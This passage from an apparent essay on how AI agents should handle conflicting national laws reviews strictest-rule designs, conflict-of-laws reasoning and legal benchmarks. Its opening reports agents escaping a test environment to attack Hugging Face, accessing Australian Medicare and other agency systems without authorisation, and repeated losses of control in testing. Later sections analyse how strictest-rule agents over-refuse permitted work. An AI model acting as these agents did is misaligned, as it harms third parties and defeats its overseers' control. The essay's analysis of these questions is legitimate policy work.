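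TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents also reached a crime-mapping tool and a fire-history service in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria, in some cases obtaining information that the agencies hadn't meant to expose. According to Live Science, OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents affected dozens of third parties. Live Science also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute documented unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents against real people and organizations during cyber tests. A company that prepared its agents only for the countries where it has customers would probably miss some of the places where its agents affect people.

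### Australia's response

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on August 11 but didn't notify Services Australia until September 10, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It emailed an inbox that the public uses to report security problems. Staff saw the email the next day and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on September 15. According to Information Age, the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

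Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident on September 24, Australian time, and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of the country's "extreme concern". By September 29, OpenAI had apologized and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

On November 10 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. It plans to create a regulator that can penalize AI companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches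 by their agents, which they could then choose whether to disclose.

The review also suggested a new criminal offense (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). A company would commit it if a model it had developed did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has agreed to consider the idea but hasn't yet proposed any wording.

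Some experts wanted a prosecution under existing law, as the title of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) indicates, but none had been reported by the beginning of December. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also asserts that the agent broke no current law. No court has decided that, and Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

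The main obstacle to prosecution in Australia is probably proving intention and knowledge, not distance. Australia's federal Criminal Code covers computer offenses committed from abroad if their results occur in Australia. But its basic offense of unauthorized access requires a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorized. The agent isn't a legal person, and OpenAI maintains that it didn't intend what happened, so prosecutors would have to find the intention and knowledge somewhere in the company. The proposed offense would avoid much of this difficulty because it depends on what precautions the company took.

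### The California lawsuit

Rob Bonta, the attorney general of OpenAI's home state of California, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The suit centers on the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack after leaving a test environment that was supposed to contain them.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about their safety. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking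 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

No court has tested these allegations. The complaint also mentions intrusions into government databases with sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That may refer to the Australian portal, but the article doesn't name Medicare, and the description would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the agent saw no patient records there.

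California is enforcing its own law against a company based in California, so the suit won't decide whether OpenAI violated Australian law. If Bonta wins, a court order to contain the agents better could still protect Services Australia as much as anyone in San Francisco. An agent designed to follow the affected person's law would have had to comply with Australian law before it opened the files, even if neither government acted.

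## Designs that follow the strictest applicable rule

An agent could look up the law of every place connected with an act and go ahead only if all of them permit it. For example, New York law allows secret recording of a call and German law forbids it, so on a call between New York and Munich the agent announces the recording. This way, it doesn't have to decide whether the user's law or the affected person's law matters more.

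### An intersection of permissions

Suppose an act is connected with n jurisdictions. Let P₁ be the set of acts that jurisdiction 1 permits, P₂ the set that jurisdiction 2 permits, and so on up to Pₙ. The agent may do only what lies in the intersection of these sets, meaning the acts that appear in every one of them:

P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Adding a jurisdiction can never enlarge P, because an act in the new intersection must be in both P and Pₙ₊₁. A single legislature can therefore take an option away from the agent, but restoring one requires every connected jurisdiction to permit it. If 19 of 20 connected countries legalize an act and the twentieth prohibits it, the agent still refuses to do it.

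The formula also shows why the rule might appeal to a cautious developer. If the applicable law is on the list, that law permits every act in P, so whatever the agent does is legal. The agent doesn't need to know which law on the list a court would choose. This holds only if the list is complete and the agent reads each law correctly.

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes a filter of this kind. Its compliance agent checks each action that other agents propose against three sets of rules: legal, environmental, and social and governance. If an action fails any of the three, the filter replaces it with the empty set, so nothing happens. The rules are grouped by type, but a filter with one set per country would work the same way. Both filters assume that doing nothing is always allowed, which is false when one country requires what another forbids.

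### How much is left

How fast P shrinks depends on how much the laws' prohibitions overlap. This table uses invented figures in which each jurisdiction forbids 5% of the useful acts an agent might perform, and the columns differ only in the amount of overlap.

| Connected jurisdictions | Identical prohibitions | Mostly shared prohibitions | Independent prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of acts remain | 95% | 95% |
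| 5 | 95% | 91% | 77% |
| 20 | 95% | 78% | 36% |

In the last column, each new jurisdiction leaves 95% of what remained, so the share is 0.95ⁿ. In the "mostly shared" column, all the jurisdictions forbid the same 4% of acts, and each forbids another 1% independently of the others.

Real laws are far from independent. Practically every country forbids fraud, theft and breaking into computers, and legislatures copy one another. The loss should therefore be well below the figures in the last column, though nobody seems to have measured it. It would presumably be much larger for gambling or political speech than for theft.

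Counting acts also overstates the loss, because the user wants a finished task. On a call to Munich, P excludes secret recording but includes recording with an announcement, so the agent can still do its job. The user loses everything only when the prohibited act is the task itself, such as placing a bet.

*SCITUS* (2026), a framework that adapts American guidance on managing AI risks to Canada, found that Canadian AI requirements are mostly additive, so an organization can meet all of them at once. It recommends doing so, which it calls "prudent compliance", partly because broad controls cost less than the legal analysis needed to find the minimum. This partly supports the strictest-rule design. But the framework covers controls that a company adds to its operations, and an extra review or log rarely stops the company from doing anything. Prohibitions on what an agent does are more likely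 to prevent useful work. The savings on legal analysis may also be smaller for an agent that can look up a statute in seconds.

Mistakes accumulate as prohibitions do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that a legal act is illegal there each time it checks a jurisdiction, and that its mistakes are independent. If it checked 20 jurisdictions, it would refuse about a third of the acts that are legal in all of them, because one mistake is enough to make it refuse.

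### Which places count as connected

The formula takes the list of jurisdictions as given, but someone has to draw it up. In the telephone example, the result depends almost entirely on that step:

| Jurisdictions counted for each call | Calls with an announcement |
|---|---|
| The user's and the called person's | 50 |
| The same, plus the operator's (Georgia) | 50 |
| The same, plus the developer's (California) | 200 |

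Georgia makes no difference because its rule is as permissive as New York's. California adds the other 150 announcements. The number of announcements also depends on whether the agent lists jurisdictions separately for each call or once for the whole task. A single list would include Germany from the beginning, so the agent would announce all 200 recordings even if California didn't count.

The California result again assumes an agent that ignores the territorial limits of California's recording rule. An agent that respected every law's limits could use a long list without refusing much more. But it would have to work out how far each provision reaches, and the design was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that work.

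*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests keeping the list short by having providers inventory an agent's external actions and note which legal rules each one triggers. The paper developed this method for EU law but raises the question of whether the same inventory could serve several countries, since most providers operate in more than one. An entry for recording a call could cite the participants' law and omit the developer's. The provider would still have to justify the omission, and an inventory wouldn't solve the problem of web pages with readers everywhere.

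### Laws that are strict in different ways

The phrase "strictest rule" implies that laws can be ranked by strictness. This works for minimum drinking ages. If one country sets the age at 18 and another at 21, any sale that meets the second country's age limit also meets the first's. The second country's law is stricter because it permits only some of the sales that the first allows.

Often neither of two laws is stricter overall. Suppose country A requires consent to record a call but lets the caller keep the recording forever, while country B allows secret recording but requires deletion within 30 days. An agent that follows both laws must ask for consent and delete the recording within 30 days, a combination that neither legislature voted for. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes how companies that can't separate their markets may likewise end up following a stricter standard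 than any single regulator required.

A developer might try to avoid this by adopting the law of the single strictest country. To identify that country, it would have to decide whether consent rules matter more than deletion rules, and there is no neutral way to do that.

The comparison is even harder when two laws protect different people. Suppose an agent handles complaints about employees for a company with offices in two countries. One country forbids revealing who made a complaint. The other forbids disciplining anyone who hasn't seen the whole complaint, including the complainant's name. The complainant and the accused would disagree about which law is stricter. If a case falls under both laws, the agent can comply only by disciplining nobody, which presumably neither legislature wanted.

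### The Brussels effect

Companies sometimes follow a strict foreign standard everywhere without having set out to obey the strictest law. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) named this phenomenon after the EU, whose rules often become global without a treaty or pressure on other governments. Most large companies can't afford to give up the European market, so they meet its standards, and many then find it cheaper to meet the same standards everywhere. Bradford calls this the de facto effect, and distinguishes it from the de jure effect, in which other legislatures copy the EU's law.

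In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect:

- The jurisdiction has a large market.
- It has the expertise to regulate and the power to punish companies that don't comply.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates things that can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers, and not things that can, such as capital.
- The company's conduct is non-divisible, which means that it can't keep different standards in different markets or that doing so isn't worthwhile.

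An agent designed to follow the strictest applicable rule would do so whether or not these conditions hold. A country with few customers and no working regulator would have the same veto over the agent as the EU, as long as it counted as connected.

The divisibility condition helps predict whether companies would build such agents without being told to. Conduct can be non-divisible for legal, technical or economic reasons. Mergers are legally non-divisible, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, although both companies were American and US authorities had cleared it. Google had technical difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it changed its practices globally. Dow Chemical applied EU chemical rules to all its production, which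 fits the economic reason. Minimum wages, by contrast, are easy to vary by country, and employers do vary them. Bradford concludes that the effect is unlikely where a company can adapt its conduct cheaply.

An agent can announce a recording to someone in Munich and a minute later record someone in Buffalo without announcing it. Adapting this way costs the operator very little, since it doesn't require a second factory or a second set of staff. Market pressure therefore gives the operator little reason to apply the German rule to calls within New York.

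Some of what agents do is still hard to divide by country. A conference call between Munich and Vienna is a single act in two countries, and an agent that doesn't know where someone is can't adapt to the local rules. Training is also hard to divide. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a company may have to split a product early in its development and then maintain two versions in parallel. They also thought that developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, might want those products to meet some EU requirements by default. So a strict rule is more likely to spread if a developer trains it into the model than if the agent looks it up before each act.

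xAI's chatbot Grok shows how readily a company can divide its service. In January 2026, after a backlash over sexualized images of women and children, the social media platform X said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, the German broadcaster, X described that restriction as applying to all users, but said it would block the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Associated Press report, Kurtenbach's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), understood the editing restriction to depend on local law as well. On either reading, X left at least one function available wherever the law allowed it.

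Strictness alone doesn't make a rule spread. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) observed that technology companies don't adopt China's stricter rules on online speech worldwide, because they don't want customers to associate them with the values behind those rules. An agent that follows the strictest rule would disregard those values and help repressive speech laws spread.

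### What has happened under the EU AI Act

Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would extend some of its requirements for high-risk systems to products sold outside the EU, particularly medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They saw only a modest chance that companies would also extend the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. They thought this might happen because dropping the disclosure outside Europe could look dishonest.

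The prediction about high-risk systems can't be tested yet because companies have no binding high-risk standard to apply abroad. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the high-risk requirements, took effect on July 27, 2026, a few days before most of them would have applied. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys.

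The delay may also let companies use release dates to exempt some products. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported before the final vote that systems on the market before the new deadlines wouldn't have to comply unless someone changed them significantly. Critics warned that this would encourage companies to release risky systems early. A strictest-rule agent would have to track such dates. A model trained on the original timetable might now apply some requirements more than a year before they take effect.

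The disclosure duty took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. If the Act covers the telephone agent, the 50 people in Germany must be told that an AI is calling. An agent that applied German law to the whole task would also tell the 150 people in New York. No published study seems to have checked whether companies have extended these announcements to people outside the EU.

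There is more research on what companies write in their own documents, but it is weaker evidence. Hajdari (2026), in *Brussels Effect*, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, 53% of those cited the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it were based outside the EU. Together, these percentages imply that about 3% of the sample, or fewer than 100 companies, were based outside the EU and cited the Act.

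Hajdari writes that these companies are not legally required to follow the Act, but some probably are, given how far it reaches beyond the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this direct application abroad from imitation by other legislatures. Direct application also differs from voluntary adoption. Disclosure documents are also weak evidence of how a company's agents behave. Only 12.4% of the companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions.

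Commentators disagree about how much the EU AI Act will influence AI governance outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU technology laws by changing only their European services, but argues that running separate AI governance systems may prove too complicated and risky. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, expects the Act to have less influence, because it is procedural and open-ended and regulators everywhere are still learning how to handle AI. He expects regulators to borrow from one another, with no single standard-setter.

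Legislatures have been slow to copy the Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Canada and Brazil as the major economies that have moved closest to it. National AI laws will therefore probably continue to differ, and each new one could remove some of a strictest-rule agent's options.

All this evidence is about companies' products and policies, and none of it shows that agents follow European law outside Europe. In the Aithos tests, models often broke European law even in European settings.

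### Is the caution worth its cost?

The design lets a developer avoid breaking any connected country's law without ranking the countries. A Californian company may not want to decide whether Germany's concern for privacy outweighs Georgia's concern for businesses, and it has no obvious authority to do so. By following both laws, it seems to avoid that decision.

An agent that follows the strictest applicable rule doesn't entirely avoid choosing between states' laws, because it treats every prohibition as more important than every permission. A permission can also be a deliberate policy, and the court in *Kearney* gave Georgia's some weight. California's rule prevailed there because California's interests would have suffered more if its rule had not been applied, not because the rule was stricter. With different facts, the same method could favor the lenient state, and a strictest-rule agent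 would then refuse something the applicable law allows.

Much of the harm from such refusals falls on users, but some falls on other people who would have benefited from the task. Kolt and colleagues describe following the law as a minimum standard for an AI system's behavior, which developers can supplement with other safeguards. Combining the laws of 20 countries would raise that minimum a long way, possibly above what any one of them requires of its own residents.

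As with home-law designs, people would also have to live with rules made by legislatures they didn't elect. Critics of the Brussels effect call it "regulatory imperialism". Bradford replies that it is mostly a by-product of the EU's efforts to build its own internal market, and that companies comply because they want access to that market. Her reply does little to help the developer of a strictest-rule agent, because the agent would follow foreign law by design, even where nobody had a commercial reason to. For example, a person in Buffalo would hear an unnecessary announcement without gaining access to any market.

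A narrow test of connection answers much of this objection. If the test considers only where the people on a call are, German law affects only calls with someone in Germany. A New Yorker who has an agent phone Munich can reasonably expect German law to matter, much as it would if she went there. That justifies the 50 announcements but not the other 150.

Another reply is to apply the strictest rule only to serious offenses. Kolt and colleagues quote recent California and New York laws on advanced AI that single out conduct which, if a human committed it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. Countries' prohibitions on these crimes largely coincide, so applying all of them would have few drawbacks, but it would also achieve little because almost any one country's law would lead to the same result. The rule would make more difference for offenses that only some countries consider serious,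 but the developer would have to decide whose view of seriousness counts. Going by the length of the prison sentence would make insulting a monarch a serious offense in some places, and a developer that writes its own list is ranking legal systems again.

The rule would be more useful if it were limited by how much caution interferes with the task. When an agent can satisfy every connected law and still finish the task, it might as well do so. If it isn't sure whether the owner of a New York phone number is in New York or Munich, it can announce that it is recording the call, which takes a few seconds. When satisfying every law would mean refusing the task, a ban in one country with a slight connection to the task shouldn't be enough reason to refuse.

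## Agents that work out the applicable law themselves

A developer could train its agent to work out which jurisdiction's law applies, instead of training it to follow a particular law. Before each important action, the agent would reason roughly as a court does in a cross-border case, then follow the law it concludes applies. To help with this, Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the agent regularly updated legal databases for each jurisdiction, which it can search as it works, and written rules for determining jurisdiction, either in the system prompt or in the software around the model.

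In the telephone example, such an agent should announce the recording only on the 50 calls to Germany, just like an agent that follows the law of the affected person's location. But it would use different connecting factors for other kinds of legal issues, so it should make fewer mistakes on tasks where the affected person's location is the wrong factor.

### The six steps

1. The agent classifies the issue as contract, tort, crime or regulation. One act can raise several. Secretly recording a call is a crime in Germany, for example, and can also give the person recorded a civil claim.
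2. It lists the jurisdictions connected with the act. For a call to Munich, these are California, Georgia, New York and Germany.
3. It applies the connecting factor for each class. For a contract, this is usually the parties' choice of law, and for a tort it is often the place where the harm occurs. For crime and regulation, the agent checks whether each state's law reaches the act.
4. It checks for mandatory rules that apply whatever step 3 produced.
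5. It finds the content of the law, including exceptions and recent changes.
6. It acts, refuses or asks a person, depending on how confident it is.

Step 3 normally produces one law per issue for a contract or tort, but it can produce several for a crime. In criminal cases, the method therefore resembles the strictest-rule design, except that a state counts only if its law covers the act. California is excluded from the telephone example at this point for that reason.

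How a claim is classified can change which law applies. Suppose the operator's agent mistakenly deletes a German business customer's files. If this is a breach of contract, the law named in the contract probably governs, which could be Georgia's. If it is a tort, German law may govern because the damage occurred there. Courts in different countries don't always agree on whether a claim is in contract or tort, so the agent can't just look up the answer.

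Mistakes can also build up from one step to the next. If an agent gets each of the six steps right a hypothetical 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right about 74% of the time. Many of these errors are harmless. An agent that confuses Georgia with New York will still apply the right rule to recording a conversation, because both states allow it with one party's consent.

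Step 6 needs a threshold. Let p be the agent's estimate of the probability that an act is illegal, h the harm if it is, and c the cost of a precaution such as announcing the recording. The agent should take the precaution when

p × h > c

A 10% chance that the person called is in Germany is enough to justify taking a few seconds to announce the recording. But h has to measure the wrong done to that person, because an agent that weighed the operator's expected penalty instead would become the "AI henchman" that the law-following proposal is meant to prevent. Someone also has to set the values of h and c, so a developer who trains an agent to use a method still has policy decisions to make.

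### The missing forum

A court uses the conflict rules of the forum, the place where it sits. An agent has no forum, so somebody has to choose its conflict rules for it. The choice matters because courts in different places, using different conflict rules, can apply different laws to the same facts.

The table shows roughly how courts in the four places would begin analyzing a civil claim over a secretly recorded call to Munich. The German row uses national law because Rome II excludes privacy claims.

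| Court | Starting rule | Law for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | The law of the place where the injury occurred | Probably German |
| New York | The law of the place with the greatest interest, which for rules about conduct is usually where the tort occurred | Probably German |
| California | The law of the place whose policy would otherwise suffer most, as in *Kearney* | Probably German |
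| Germany | The law of the place where the person responsible acted, unless the injured person chooses the law of the place where the harm occurred | Georgia or New York law, or German law if the person called chooses it |

The German court is the only one that doesn't start by applying the law that protects the person in Munich. That person can insist on German law, but only once there is a lawsuit, and the agent has to decide before the call. The agent could reasonably assume that people will choose the law that protects them. In this case it needs to announce the recording anyway, because German criminal law prohibits secret recording whichever law governs the civil claim.

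The table also contains a possible loop. Georgia's rule points to German law. If "German law" includes Germany's conflict rules, these may point back to the place where the operator acted, which is arguably Georgia. Lawyers call this problem renvoi. Rome I and Rome II mostly avoid it by excluding a country's conflict rules when they refer to its law. A developer should probably tell its agent to do the same.

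There are several ways to supply the missing forum, and none of them is neutral:

- The developer could use its home courts' conflict rules. This would be less intrusive than exporting its home law, since California's conflict rules often select another place's law. But people abroad would still depend on a choice that California made.
- The operator could name the conflict rules. It could then pick a set that tends to lead to lenient laws, which would be harder to notice than naming a lenient law directly.
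- The agent could predict which court would hear a dispute and use that court's rules. This comes closest to the applicable law when a lawsuit is likely. When nobody is likely to sue, the agent has no obvious court to imagine.
- The agent could apply the rules of every court that might hear the case and act only if all the results allow it. This is a milder version of the strictest-rule design, with the same tendency to refuse too much.
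- The developer could write one set of conflict rules for all its agents, perhaps modeled on Rome II. The rules would be predictable, but a private company would be doing work that normally belongs to legislatures and courts.

The third option builds on the Fordham article's suggestion that agents predict how a court would rule. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars at the University of Cambridge in August 2025, repeats the idea but still doesn't say which court's rulings agents should predict. It also warns that judicial opinions are imperfect data, because judges often intentionally leave out part of the reasoning behind a decision. A model trained on conflict-of-laws opinions might therefore learn more about how judges justify their choice of law than about how they make it.

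I would prefer published rules written by the developer, as long as they give great weight to where the affected person is. Outsiders could then at least read the rules and object to them.

### Where the 200 calls stop being easy

In this example, almost any sensible set of conflict rules leads to 50 announcements, but small changes to the facts can make different sets of rules produce different results.

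One source of disagreement is the difference between presence and residence. If someone who lives in Munich takes the call while on holiday in Buffalo, conflict rules based on where the conversation takes place select New York law, while those based on where people live select German law, and both are defensible.

The location of the servers, which the example leaves out, could affect the other 150 calls. Suppose the recording software runs in a data center in Washington state, which generally requires everyone's consent. In *State v. Fowler* (2006), Washington's Supreme Court judged whether a recording was lawful by the law of the place where it was made. Under that approach, Washington's rule might cover every call between two people in New York, although neither has any connection with Washington. *Kearney* gives much more weight to where the people on the call are. A careful lawyer could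 therefore advise the operator to announce all 200 recordings or only 50.

An agent that works out the law itself should be able to recognize a disagreement like this and either take an easy precaution or ask. It should also record which facts and conflict rules it relied on, so that someone can check the result. The workshop proceedings describe research on argument graphs, diagrams that set out each step between the sources of law and a legal conclusion. These graphs could be useful here because a wrong result might come from any of the six steps.

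### Tests of jurisdiction and conflict of laws

The best-known test of reasoning about jurisdiction is part of *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks. In one task, a model reads where a defendant lives, what dealings they had with a state and what the claim against them is, then decides whether a court in that state has personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. In six others, it decides whether a US federal court can hear a case because the parties come from different states and enough money is at stake.

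On the group of tasks that includes these, GPT-4 averaged 89.9%, Claude-1 79.5% and GPT-3.5 78.0%. Some errors were basic. In a case about an exploding bicycle seat, Claude-1 wrote that the seller lived in Louisiana, although the facts didn't include this. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself when it wrote that two people weren't from different states because they were from different states. These results are out of date, as the workshop proceedings report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on *LegalBench* as a whole. These tasks also test only whether a court can hear a case, which doesn't settle the applicable law.

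*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the subject. It uses exam questions from the University of Zurich's law faculty, and 36 of the 2,541 open questions in its test set come from a course on private international law. GPT-5 had the highest average score on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100, graded by other AI models. On a later set of questions with 16 possible answers each, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got about 52% right.

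Models did better on international questions than on questions about Swiss law. That isn't good evidence about choice of law, because the international group also includes courses on subjects such as US business law and human rights. In addition, many of the Swiss questions were in German, and models generally did worse in German. The 36 questions would be a useful but small start for a proper test.

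No published benchmark devoted to choice-of-law reasoning turned up in a search for this section's subject, which was not exhaustive.

### Which law models assume

Before an agent can apply conflict rules, it has to notice that more than one jurisdiction's law could apply. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether models do. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as "Legal protections against discrimination" without naming a country, and gave them in English and Mandarin to seven American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 responses relied on.

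With no added instructions, the models often avoided choosing one country's rules. In English, about 70% of the American models' responses compared several countries or stayed general, and 29% relied on US rules. In Mandarin, 43% relied on Chinese rules. When Wang and Suresh told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the English responses relied on US rules and 53.3% of the Mandarin responses relied on Chinese rules. Every model showed this pattern, including the Chinese models, which favored US rules in English.

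That last instruction is probably the closest to an agent's situation, because an agent can describe several countries' laws in a chat but must choose one course of action when it makes a call. But a real task contains addresses, names and other clues that these prompts deliberately left out. The study therefore shows what models default to when they have no clues, but doesn't test how well they use clues. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location or state which country its answer covers. An agent could do the same before acting.

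*WildSEEK* (2026), which evaluates answers to information-seeking questions, has a grading rule against assuming US law when nothing in the question suggests a US context. An answer that presents American employment law as universal fails, unless it says prominently that the information is specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules.

### Knowing the law once the country is known

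Step 5 looks much easier for current models, at least when someone has already named the country. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has 6,149 questions built from facts that Chinese, Californian and German law may treat differently. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need a legal representative's consent in Germany.

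The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the model answers under one named law. In the second, it picks the option that correctly states the results under all three laws. In the third, it has a pool of possible conclusions and must match the right one to each jurisdiction. These are the scores on the part of the data reserved for testing:

| Model | One named law | Pick the correct set of three | Match each conclusion |
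|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can know the rules and still attach them to the wrong legal system. This would be a serious weakness in an agent comparing several laws, but I doubt it is as large as it looks. The second task already requires the model to match each conclusion to its jurisdiction, and GPT-5.6 did that almost perfectly. On the third task, it got each of the three jurisdictions right about half the time and all three right 43.7% of the time, so it usually got all three right or all three wrong. Trouble with the answer format could produce the same pattern.

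The high scores may also overstate the models' ability. A question entered the benchmark only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had all agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources, which would have removed many questions that models find hard. Even so, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only about 60 out of 100 for citing the right legal authorities in the first task.

The accuracy of smaller models varied much more between jurisdictions. Qwen3-14B answered 94.8% of the single-law questions correctly for China and 90.9% for California, but only 61.0% for Germany. If an operator ran its telephone agent on a small model to save money, the agent might be least reliable on the 50 calls where the law is strict.

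Yang and colleagues also gave models a searchable collection of legal sources, similar to the databases that Kolt and colleagues suggest. This helped some models choose the right answer but did little to improve the combined score for answers and citations. Training models further on the benchmark's own examples helped more.

All of these questions name the jurisdictions, so even high scores on both American and German law are no evidence that a model can tell which one applies. The workshop proceedings call dependence on jurisdiction an inherent limitation of many legal evaluations, because law and legal practice vary from place to place. A high score on American law is therefore weak evidence that a model knows German law.

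### Tests of agents

An agent that knows the law may also fail to obey it while doing a job. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave agents ordinary requests that they could carry out either legally or illegally. Each request was set in an organization in the EU and involved data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination or scientific misconduct. The researchers wrote 60 requests, used a model to expand them to 600, and ran each one ten times. They then compared the settings the agent chose for its software tools with a list of what EU law allows.

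Gemini 2.5 Flash acted legally in 55.3% of runs, the best result among seven models. GPT-4.1 did so in 49.5%, and Qwen3 14B came last with 38.1%. Adding the text of the relevant EU articles to the prompt made a negligible difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model the researchers tested this way. All seven models are now out of date. The expanded requests also varied in quality. In the worst category, agents used the necessary tool in only about 30% of runs, and the researchers had to discard the rest.

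More detailed prompts helped more in the Aithos tests than in *EU-Agent-Bench*, but the Aithos agents' instructions required them to break the law, while every request in *EU-Agent-Bench* could be carried out legally. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent could complete step 5 and still fail at step 6.

Neither study tested steps 1 to 4, because the setting was in Europe and European law applied throughout. Other agent tests don't cover these steps either. Lichkovski and colleagues compared twelve benchmarks, including their own, and found that nine weren't based on any particular legal system, two were based on Chinese law and one on EU law.

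### A test that nobody seems to have run

Kolt and colleagues call for evaluations of how accurately AI systems determine jurisdiction in practice. There do not yet seem to be any that test agents while they act.

Such a test could use pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. In one pair, an agent has to call and record a person who is in Buffalo in one version and in Munich in the other. The agent should announce the recording only in the Munich version. In another pair, only the language of the request or the developer's address changes, and the agent's behavior should stay the same. Sometimes the prompt should leave out the person's location, so that the agent has to find it in a contact list or ask for it, and sometimes a person with a German phone number should be in New York.

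The test would have to score separately which jurisdictions the agent listed, which law it selected, whether it understood that law, and what it did. An agent that announced every recording would never break the consent rule in the telephone example, but it would have misapplied New York law 150 times. Telling the agent the applicable law in a control version would help distinguish agents that can't identify the law from those that know it and ignore it.

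The researchers would also have to supply a forum. They could give the agent Germany's conflict rules in one run and Georgia's in another, and check whether its choice of law changed when it should. Conflicts lawyers from several countries should agree on the correct answers beforehand. Where they can't agree, the agent should get credit for asking a person or taking a precaution that satisfies all their views.

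## When national laws contradict each other or command wrongs

When national laws differ, an agent can usually satisfy both by obeying the stricter one. On a call between New York and Munich, for example, an agent that announces the recording complies with the law in both places, because New York allows secret recording but doesn't require it. Contradictory duties, where one jurisdiction requires what another forbids, are rarer and harder to handle because no act or omission satisfies both.

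The US Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993). Several US states had accused London reinsurers of conspiring to restrict the insurance available to Americans. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The Court found no true conflict, because British law didn't require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws.

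The strictest-rule design, in which an agent may do only what every connected jurisdiction permits, fails when legal duties contradict each other. Suppose country 1 orders a company to hand over a file and country 2 forbids it. No action is then legal in both countries, and even doing nothing breaks country 1's law. An agent that stops whenever it has no permitted action obeys country 2, though its design gives it no reason to prefer country 2's law.

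### Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland

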